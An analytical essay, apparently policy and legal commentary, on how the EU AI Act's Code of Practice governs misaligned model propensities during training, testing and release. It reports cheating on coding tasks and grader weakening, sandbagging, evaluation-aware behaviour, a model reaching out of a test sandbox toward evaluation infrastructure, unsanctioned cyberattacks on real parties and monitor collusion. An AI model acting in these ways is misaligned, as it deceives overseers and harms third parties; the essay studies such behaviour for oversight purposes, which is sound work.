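| Colluding with other AI | A model that monitors another one ignores its misconduct |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI | Two agents keep undoing each other's work |

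The list is not exhaustive, and the Code does not require a separate test for each item. A propensity matters if it could contribute to a systemic risk, which rules out harmless habits such as writing long sentences. Flattery could qualify in a model with millions of users, because the Code gives public mental health as an example of what may be at risk.

The chapter does not specify whose intent a model should be aligned with. This matters because a model that obeys a criminal user is aligned with that user's intent. The word "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification" makes sense because the Code also calls for safeguards that survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, so some resistance to change is desirable.

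### From tests to an estimate of risk

Under Commitment 3, the signatory starts by gathering information that does not depend on the particular model, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. It then evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art. These may include benchmarks, simulations and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They may also include *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful tendency in order to study it. Some testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour.

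Some developers already test for several of the listed propensities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic publicly describes its tests of the model. The card has sections on honesty, reward hacking, escapes from restricted test environments and whether the model tries to protect its goals from training.

*Risk modelling* means working out the steps by which a scenario could lead to harm. In the grader scenario, the developer would ask how likely the model is to weaken a grader, whether a reviewer would notice, and what the next model might learn as a result. The developer would then combine this analysis with its test results to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

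The Code accepts an estimate in the form of a label, such as "moderate", instead of a number, and developers do use labels. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company explained that it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outsiders would struggle to show that such a label was wrong. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides based on "vibes". Mowshowitz still considers most of the resulting decisions good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

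### What counts as a rigorous test

Appendix 3 sets the standard for evaluations in the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before release. Evaluations must be reproducible and have both *internal validity*, meaning the result is accurate for the test setting, and *external validity*, meaning the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Internal validity depends partly on the number of runs. If a model disables its monitor in one run out of 1,000, a developer that does 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Code mentions large enough samples as one way to show internal validity but sets no minimum.

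A model can also make a capability score less reliable by cheating, but the record of that cheating is useful evidence of a propensity. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating it detects in its capability tests as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, a configuration error had made a cybersecurity task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

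*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full range of behaviour, for example with better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or fine-tuning. A signatory's elicitation must at least match the skills of the attackers in its scenarios and the tools the model is likely to have in real use. The signatory must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). In tests up to December 2025, the British institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

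Elicitation is better suited to measuring capabilities than propensities. A developer testing whether a model can write malware needs to see its best attempt, but one testing whether it tends to deceive people needs to know how often it does so in ordinary use. Strong elicitation can create the behaviour it is meant to measure. For instance, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned, but this reveals little about how the original model tended to behave. For propensities, the requirement to match real use is therefore more useful than the requirement to match attackers.

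### What evaluators can see

Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The Code also entitles them to adequate resources:

- **Access to the model:** where appropriate, this includes its chain of thought, its activations (the internal signals it produces while working) and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information:** they receive the model's specification, "relevant training data", test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
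- **Time:** at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Support:** they need enough staff, engineering help and computing power to repeat tests and fix faults.

Access to training data could show an evaluator whether the model had already seen the test questions, or whether the developer had trained it on stories about well-behaved AI that resembled the test scenarios. The list does not include reward functions, training environments or records of the training run. An evaluator could ask for these as "other technical details", but that phrase concerns access to the model, so the developer could dispute the request.

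The 20 days are a reference point, and a signatory can argue that less time was enough. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release and could see the model's reasoning. METR ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. The assessment was done under an unpaid agreement and concerned the model's ability to do AI research, so it does not show whether Anthropic met the Code's standard for propensities.

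### When outside evaluators are required

A signatory must have both its own staff and independent outsiders evaluate the model. The outsiders must not depend on the signatory financially or operationally, and must be free from its control when they reach their conclusions. The duty to use outsiders does not apply in two cases.

In the first case, the company cannot find anyone qualified. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

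In the second, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For the new model, the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, any increase in its scores on relevant benchmarks must be negligible or minor, and there must be no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

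A developer's most capable new model will usually fail the exemption's benchmark condition, so outsiders will have to test it. The exemption is more worrying for a retrained version of an existing model, because further reinforcement learning could alter the model's goals without changing its benchmark scores. The third condition covers differences in propensities only if they are "known", and a developer that had not tested for a new tendency would not know of it. The AI Office could respond by pointing to the Code's requirement that developers allow a wide safety margin for missing information.

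### Testing the result of training

Suppose again that a monitor catches a model cheating on coding tasks halfway through reinforcement learning, and that the developer repairs the tests and continues training. Commitment 2 requires the developer to take relevant information about the model into account, which presumably includes the cheating. Under Commitment 3, the developer must then test whether the model has tendencies that could lead to a systemic risk.

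If the tests find nothing, Commitment 3 does not require the developer to investigate what the model learned from cheating, or whether an earlier checkpoint would have been safer. If they find a harmful tendency, the developer must estimate the risk but need not identify the training decision responsible. On the four-level scale, this is a duty to test for bad goals once they exist. Later commitments cover what the developer must do about a bad result.

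A good argument for this approach is that developers cannot always trace a tendency to its cause, as with biased reasoning in Claude models. A legal duty to explain where every tendency came from might therefore produce little more than guesses, but a developer can test for deception without explaining how it arose.

Knowing about training helps an evaluator decide where to look. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the company's training processes as separate evidence about whether a model could have severe, unnoticed misalignment. Based on that evidence, it considers it "somewhat unlikely" that training produced such misalignment. Its conclusion from the alignment assessment, which examines the model directly, is the more confident "unlikely". The Code requires evidence from examining the model and leaves evidence about training largely to the developer.

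The testing rules have some indirect influence on training, because the Code lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show internal validity. A developer that trains a model on close copies of its safety tests weakens the evidence from those tests, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test.

Another is to use reasoning that evaluators can read and that reflects what is going on inside the model. Penalising a model's reasoning during training makes it harder to show that the reasoning does reflect this, and less obvious decisions can have the same effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could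 also solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

The Code gives both practices only as examples of how to show validity, so it prohibits neither decision. A developer that made those decisions would mainly have to find other evidence of validity.

### Do models recognise tests?

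An evaluation has little external validity if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it does in ordinary use, for instance if it suspects a test everywhere.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test affects what its models do. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activations to review transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the company's system card:

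| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures do not show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A developer that wanted to rely on the audit under the Code would need such an estimate, because the result has to be a guide to behaviour outside the test.

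A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice describes the results as very tentative.

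OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect purposes shifting its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

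The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also contained a hint about what the test measured. Together they suggest that a model can behave better or worse in tests than in real use, depending on what it infers the test is about, so a developer cannot correct for the difference by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse.

A model's bad behaviour can also cause real harm when the model suspects it is being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI later recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds,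 that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

Good results are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Evaluators with access to a model's activations are more likely to settle such a question than those who see only its answers.

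### Does the duty tighten as methods improve?

Defenders of the Code can reply that it already accounts for this problem. Its definition of deception covers a model underperforming when it detects an evaluation. It also requires evaluations to be at least *state of the art*, which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what most providers accept as best practice. A signatory that used 2025 methods on a 2027 model could therefore be in breach even if the text had not changed. If a better method appears after release, or new findings materially undermine the external validity of earlier tests, the signatory may have to reassess the model and update its report to the AI Office.

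This makes the Code more durable than a fixed list of tests. Based on research on test awareness, the AI Office could already expect a signatory to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, or to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it classifies its situation as a test.

But even the best available method may be inadequate, and models may improve faster than the methods do. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". Developers acknowledge the limits too. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that test awareness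 is more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits each fall short.

The Code's requirement of external validity appears stricter than its requirement to use the state of the art, because test results must be a usable guide to real behaviour. If no existing method could produce such results for a particular propensity, a signatory could not meet the standard on a strict reading. However, the Code allows a signatory to show external validity by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real world. A developer could therefore describe a test's weaknesses thoroughly and argue that it had complied, without knowing how the model would behave after release.

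## Can the Code stop or change a training run?

Once a developer has estimated its model's risks through testing, Commitments 1, 4, 5 and 6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter determine what the developer must do about them. The European Commission publishes the chapter on its page for the Code.

Only Measure 4.2 could halt a training run. Under it, a signatory will "only proceed with the development" of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. But the signatory largely decides what counts as acceptable, when to check and how to fix a problem. The Code is therefore more likely to delay a release than to interrupt training.

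### Checks during training

Under Commitment 1, a signatory must write a Framework and follow it. The Framework must name and justify the *trigger points* at which the signatory will run extra tests over the model's life. The Code suggests defining these points by measures such as time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access. The tests can be automated, and they do not have to meet the standard of rigour that applies before release.

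In the full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this at least before placing the model on the market, and again if something later undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

The choice of trigger points can determine whether anyone checks the model while its goals are changing. For example, a developer might plan to use 4 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and another 10^26 for reinforcement learning. If it tests the model each time the total doubles from 10^25, the last test comes at 3.2 × 10^26 operations, during pretraining. The next would come at 6.4 × 10^26, but the run ends at 5 × 10^26, so no test is scheduled during reinforcement learning. The AI Office could object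 to this plan because trigger points must be "appropriate", but the Code does not require a trigger point at each stage of training.

Between trigger points, the developer must still assess risks continuously. Measure 1.2 requires it to widen the assessment, or carry out a full one, depending on the results of its lighter tests, its monitoring after release and any serious incidents. It must also account for these results in its safeguards. This list does not clearly include an alert from a monitor that watches the training run, but a regulator could argue that such a monitor is a lighter test, since the Code gives automated evaluations as an example of one.

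### Acceptable risk depends on capability

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires each signatory to write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code sets no general limit, such as a maximum probability of disaster. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control, the criteria must include *tiers*, which are measurable levels of risk. The signatory must define the tiers by the model's capabilities and may also use its propensities or other measures. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached.

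For example, a developer might set a tier for loss of control at the ability to complete a week of AI research without help. Two models with that ability would be in the same tier even if one cheated on half of its coding tasks and the other never cheated. The developer could add a condition about cheating, but Measure 4.1 does not require one.

Loss of control depends on a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, so a tier based on capability alone leaves out part of the risk. Capability is still a reasonable starting point, because it is easier to measure and a badly behaved model that can do very little is unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

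Other parts of Measure 4.1 partly make up for this. The developer must explain how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for uncertainty and consider everything it learned from its risk analysis, including tests of the model's propensities. If those tests showed that the model deceived its supervisors, the developer would struggle to defend a decision based only on the model's capability tier.

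### Two readings of Measure 4.2

Measure 4.2 applies to developing a model, making it available on the market and using it. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

On a strict reading, the developer must pause training once the risks are no longer acceptable, and may resume only after adding safeguards and reassessing the model. This reading fits the wording, because the measure lists development separately from release. Article 55 of the Act also covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Code's recitals call for safeguards throughout a model's life, including before release, and say the Code should be interpreted to serve the purpose of limiting systemic risk.

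The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, summarises Measure 4.2 as a rule about "go/no-go decisions" for development, release and use. Its *Overview of the Code of Practice* also places the decision on acceptable risk before further development or deployment. But these summaries are short and do not address the argument for a narrower reading.

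That argument starts from Measure 1.2, which makes the decision on acceptable risk part of the full assessment. This assessment is normally due only before release, so Measure 4.2 might have no effect until then. The market restrictions listed in Measure 4.2 also concern the model's availability and do not include pausing training. The word "development" would still have a meaning on this reading, because it could refer to further training of a model already on the market.

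The strict reading is also impractical if it requires a full evaluation before any development. A developer cannot fully evaluate a model that does not exist, so it could never start training. A defender of the strict reading could reply that a developer can judge a planned model from forecasts and tests of earlier models. Measure 4.2 gives this reply some support, since it covers foreseeable risks.

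The wording best supports a position between the two. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment "at least" before release, but this is a minimum, and bad results may require one sooner. If an assessment halfway through a run finds the risks unacceptable, nothing in Measure 4.2 allows the developer to continue training and deal with the problem at the end. But the Code does not set a point during training when the developer must decide whether the risks are acceptable. A developer that sets few trigger points and lenient risk tiers could therefore finish a run without having to consider a pause.

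### What changed between the drafts

The Code's drafting history gives each side some support. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) had more detailed rules on training than the final text. The table compares the two.

| Subject | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the Framework | Before the final training run starts | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
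| Checks during training | At milestones set in advance, for example every two- to four-fold rise in effective compute | Lighter tests at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies |
| A model approaching a high tier | More evidence before the next milestone | A wider or full assessment, depending on results |
| Risk tiers | Defined by capability, harmful scenarios or other terms, with one tier marking unacceptable risk | Defined by capability, with propensities optional and one tier not yet reached |
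| Stopping development | The Framework lists conditions for not proceeding | The developer proceeds only if the risks are acceptable |

*Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for improvements in efficiency. A model going from 10^25 to 10^27 operations of effective compute would have passed three to six of the milestones in the example. The second draft also applied milestones to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and suggested more frequent checks late in training. However, the checks were mainly meant to catch gains in capability, so even these might not have coincided with a change in the model's goals.

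The new deadline for the Framework loosens the requirement less than it seems to. A company developing its first systemic-risk model has up to six weeks to complete the Framework after learning that the model will reach the computing threshold, including the two weeks allowed for that notification. If the company plans its computing budget early, the six weeks could end before training begins.

The change to the tiers matters more for a model's goals. Under the second draft, a developer could have defined a tier by a harmful scenario, such as a model disabling its monitor, without referring to a general level of capability. The final Code requires each tier to be defined by capability, though the developer may add such behaviour to the definition.

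The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed signatories to using their risk assessment to "inform the decision" on whether to proceed with development. The final Code is worded more firmly. Signatories must base the decision on their risk assessment and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The third draft supplemented its commitments with separate measures, so this phrase alone is not enough to judge how strict that draft was.

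The third draft also removed the numerical targets, including one that called for every identified risk to have a tier marking it as unacceptable.

The Code's treatment of training data also changed. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, commenting on the third draft, welcomed a greater focus on how broad design decisions, "especially training data", shape a model's risks. The final Code includes reviews of training data among the ways to gather background information about a risk, but its examples are signs of poisoning or tampering. A developer that follows these examples would look for interference by others rather than question its own choice of data.

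The drafters removed the milestones for checking a model, which defenders of the release reading can cite, but they also strengthened the rule about proceeding, which supports the strict reading. The AI Office will have considerable influence over which reading prevails, because the Code calls for an interpretation in line with the Office's guidance. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the second draft, had already argued that ambiguities in the text gave the AI Office wide discretion.

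### The developer chooses the remedy

Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout the model's life. They must hold up against people who try to get around them, for instance by fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples. Three of them can affect what a model learns:

- filtering training data, including data that might lead to bad propensities such as an unfaithful chain of thought;
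- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests;
- emerging methods, such as those that make the model's reasoning more transparent.

The other examples mostly concern how people use the finished model. They include filtering its output, limiting access to vetted users and giving others tools to reduce the risk. A developer whose model has learned to cheat could therefore retrain it, or leave it unchanged and add a monitor that blocks suspicious actions. Either could be enough if it made the risk acceptable.

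The drafters wanted this flexibility because, as they explained in a note to the second draft, a fixed list of mitigations might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". The experiments on penalising a model's reasoning support this concern. A rule requiring developers to penalise any reasoning about cheating might have seemed sensible in 2024, but it could have taught models to hide the cheating.

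The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which should rule out a remedy that only makes a problem harder to see. If the developer penalised the model's reasoning and then reported that its monitor found less cheating, the AI Office could reject this as evidence of reduced risk. The AI Office would have a weaker case against a developer that combined such a penalty with other measures that worked.

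A dispute over which remedy is best would be harder to resolve. According to the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art, who should decide or how to judge competing claims. If the AI Office preferred to return to an earlier checkpoint and the developer preferred to repair the tests, they would have no agreed procedure for deciding which was better.

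The Code is much more specific about security. For example, Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 require a developer to encrypt stored model parameters with at least 256-bit security, or to use another method that achieves the same objective. The drafters were evidently willing to prescribe methods where established ones existed, but there is no comparable consensus on how to correct a model's goals.

One of these security rules does reach into training. Appendix 4.4 requires developers to check training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, so the rule could apply to a model that writes training examples for its successor. The rule would not normally apply to a model that exploits faulty tests without altering training data, and it does not cover a developer's own poor choices, such as rewarding a model for flattery.

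Even a careful check could miss harmful data. The number sequences that passed on misalignment in the experiment looked harmless, and nobody had tampered with them. Commitment 6 also exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose parameters are free to download.

### Models no riskier than an earlier one

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2, its developer gets some smaller exemptions besides the one from outside testing before release. The developer need not give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the comparison holds for every identified risk, the developer also need not update that report every six months. Measure 4.2 still requires the developer to determine that the new model's risks are acceptable.

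A developer that has caught its model cheating must consider whether the cheating is a known difference that rules out the exemptions. This may give developers a reason not to check closely for cheating.

The first draft of the Code required the report on a model to match the documents a company used for its internal decisions. The drafters removed this requirement after some respondents objected, partly because it could have led legal departments to demand strict approval before staff researched systemic risks.

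A developer can also lose the exemptions later. If it discovers that the earlier model had learned to cheat too, that model may no longer be a valid reference. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

### The cheating model, step by step

We can apply these rules to the developer whose monitor catches a model cheating on its coding tasks halfway through reinforcement learning. The developer's Framework places a model in the top tier for loss of control when it can complete a week of AI research without help. At that tier, a person must review every change the model makes to the company's training software.

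The outcome depends on how capable the model is. The table compares two models, one that can do one day of research without help and one that can do ten days.

| Provision | Model below the top tier | Model above the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.2, checks | The developer must run its planned tests and widen the assessment if the results call for it | The same, but reaching the tier is a strong reason for a full assessment now |
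| Measure 4.1, acceptable risk | It may accept the risk largely because of the model's limited capability, if it can justify this despite the cheating | It must show that its safeguards make the risk acceptable, and define a higher tier that the model has not reached |
| Measure 4.2, proceeding | It may continue, unless the risk will foreseeably soon be unacceptable | If the risk is unacceptable, it must pause on the strict reading, but may continue until release on the release reading |
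| Measure 5.1, safeguards | It must have appropriate safeguards but chooses them itself | The same, and it must also carry out the human review in its Framework |
| Appendix 4.4, tampering | It must check its training data, but need not treat the cheating as tampering | The same |
| Appendix 2, exemptions | It may use them only if the cheating does not materially increase the risk | It will rarely qualify, because the model is probably much more capable than its predecessor |

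With the less capable model, the developer can fix the tests and continue training the same day. It may return to a checkpoint from before the cheating, but the Code does not require this. Before release, the developer must test whether the model has a harmful tendency and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable.

Measure 4.2 covers risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable. So if the developer expects this model to reach the top tier before the run ends, on the strict reading it must have the human review ready before the model reaches that tier.

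For the more capable model, the outcome depends largely on why the risk is unacceptable. If the only reason is that the company has not yet set up its human review, then on the strict reading it must pause training, introduce the review and reassess the model. It could then resume from the same checkpoint with the model's tendency to cheat intact, so the Code would have stopped the run without changing the model's goals.

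The cheating might also make the risk unacceptable despite the review, for example if the model hides its changes so well that reviewers miss them. The developer must then reduce the risk. It could go back to an earlier checkpoint, retrain the model or add stronger controls. Repairing the tests would remove the immediate reward for cheating, but the developer would still need evidence from the new assessment that the model no longer posed an unacceptable risk.

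On the release reading, the developer could postpone all of this until the run was over. Returning to the checkpoint might then mean discarding weeks of training rather than a few days, so the developer would have a stronger financial reason to keep the model and control its output instead.

On the four-level scale of legal reach, both models are subject to duties to test and justify. Measure 4.2 adds a limit by forbidding the developer to proceed while the risk is unacceptable. The two readings differ on whether this limit can apply during the run. Under either reading, the limit does not dictate which checkpoint, reward or data the developer uses next.

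### Company Frameworks and promises to pause

Much of what the Code requires already had some precedent in company documents. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. Fewer companies had published anything similar to the rest.

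A relevant passage may be less demanding than the measure it resembles, and a company may not do everything it has written down. So the comparison is compatible with CSET's judgement that the final chapter went far beyond industry practice. Stelling and colleagues also note that their findings do not show whether any company complies with the law.

Several companies had safety frameworks by the autumn of 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared the Code with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and similar documents from Meta and xAI. METR (2025) published a template in August, based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. A company that uses the template still has to decide what level of risk to accept and when to test its models.

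The final Code requires a Framework to give a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each tier, and to explain whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. It does not require the Framework to include a promise to pause training or a list of conditions for pausing.

A voluntary promise to pause training can still have legal weight, because Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement the measures in their Frameworks. If a Framework committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain tier without adequate safeguards, the AI Office could treat a failure to stop as a failure to follow the Code. This would be true on either reading of Measure 4.2, because the duty to pause would come from the company's Framework.

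The company could also remove the promise from its Framework without the AI Office's permission. It must keep the Framework at least state of the art, record how and why it changed it, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A company that expected its next model to reach the tier could therefore drop the promise before training began, provided it could still justify how it would keep the risk acceptable.

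## Do the duties apply before a model is released?

A model's goals form during training, often months before anyone outside the company can use it. If the duties for general-purpose models start only on release, the AI Office can judge the finished model but has no authority over the training run that produced it. The Act's articles mostly support this narrow scope, while its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose), the Code and the Commission's guidelines support a wider one. No court has decided the question.

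Suppose a developer trains a model with systemic risk from January to June and plans to release it in September. In March, a monitor detects the model cheating on coding tasks. On the narrow reading, the developer has no duty under Article 55 in March and only has to complete its assessment by September. On the wide reading, it must already assess and reduce the risk in March. On an intermediate reading, release triggers the duties, but the AI Office can then ask what the developer did in March. If the developer abandons the model in August, it had a duty under Article 55 only on the wide reading.

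### The case for starting at release

Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model outside this definition cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so Article 55 would not cover it.

Article 2 adds two exemptions. Paragraph 6 exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Recital 25 confirms that the second exemption includes product-oriented research, so a company keeps the exemption even if it hopes to sell the result.

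Lawyers have used these provisions to dispute that the Act covers incidents during testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Their case is strong because paragraph 8 explicitly exempts testing. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", and a regulator could argue that an agent which breaks into a real company during a test meets that description. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned field test much better than an unplanned break-in.

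The narrow reading also has practical advantages. A company that risks a fine of 3% of its turnover should be able to tell from the articles when its duties begin. Exempt research must still comply with other EU law under paragraph 8.

### The case for the whole lifecycle

Under Recital 114, providers of systemic-risk models should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle" and evaluate a model before its first release. Under Recital 115, they should report a serious incident caused by a model's "development or use". Article 55 itself covers risks that stem from development, and Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before training ends. These provisions would achieve little if the Act covered nothing that happened before release.

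The Code takes the same approach, and its recitals expressly include development before a model reaches the market. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run. Any later training by the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. Recital 97 supports this well. It exempts some purely internal use from the duties for models, but states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The policy argument is also strong, because a model that can attack other companies from inside a laboratory is dangerous whether or not anyone can buy it.

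Recitals help courts interpret articles but cannot override them. Recital 97 also repeats that the definition excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. One can therefore argue that "always" applies only to models that already meet the definition.

The intermediate reading reconciles most of this text. Recitals 25 and 97 both preserve the duty to comply once research leads to a product, and a developer cannot complete an evaluation before release unless it starts earlier. Under this reading, though, the AI Office might learn about a bad training decision only once it is expensive to reverse.

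### A model still in training

A developer that intends to release its model is least able to ignore the Act during training, because it may have to notify the Commission and, if it has signed the Code, run its planned tests before training ends. Whether it must also pause a run depends on how Measure 4.2 is read, which is disputed.

But if Article 2(8) puts a training run outside the Act, a signatory that skipped a test during training in March would have broken only a voluntary commitment, and the Commission could not fine it for that. The skipped test could still count against the signatory when it released the model in September, because it would then have to show that it had assessed the model properly.

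The wide reading is hardest to defend for a prototype that the developer never intends to release. The prototype would have a lifecycle under the guidelines because it went through a large pretraining run, but having a lifecycle does not by itself make its developer a provider. Under the articles alone, such a model is probably exempt as long as the company only studies it.

### A model used only inside the company

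Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines *internal deployment* as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Besides using an unreleased model for research, staff might use it to answer customers' questions, maintain the company's servers or write training tasks for the next model.

Under the Commission's test, a model used internally counts as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that drafts replies to European customers would probably meet this test. One that helps two researchers summarise papers would not, but it might still be in scope if it carried systemic risk, because of the word "always" in recital 97.

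Using a model to develop other models falls between these examples. A regulator could argue that the work is essential because the company's next product depends on it. The company could reply that customers receive the next model, not the one that helped build it, and that Article 2 exempts research. This question matters for training because an internal model that writes tasks or grades answers can influence its successors' goals. Andrš considers it especially important if AI systems begin to create new versions of themselves without human help.

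*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways Article 2(1) could bring internal deployment under the Act, along with objections based on the research exemptions. Article 2(1)(c), one of these provisions, covers companies outside the EU if people inside it use the output of their AI systems. Because it mentions systems and not models, it is a better basis for applying the Act's rules on systems than for applying Article 55, which covers models.

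The word "sole" may be the regulator's best argument against applying the research exemption in Article 2(6). A company that develops a model for research and then uses it to run part of its business can no longer claim that research is its only purpose.

### A new version of a released model

If a developer releases its model in September and starts another round of reinforcement learning in October, the new run counts as further development of the same model under the guidelines. The duties in Article 55 already apply, and the developer cannot easily argue that the run takes place before the model is placed on the market. If the model starts cheating in October, the developer must account for this in its continuing risk assessment, even if it has not yet offered the new version to anyone.

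The guidelines' approach seems better than letting the developer claim that the new version is a different model because customers cannot yet use it. That claim would fit the ordinary meaning of "release", but it would let a company escape its continuing duties by renaming a checkpoint. Under the guidelines, two similar runs can have a different legal status, because retraining a released model falls within the duties, while a new pretraining run for its successor starts a new lifecycle and reopens the dispute about scope.

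### The attacks of summer 2026

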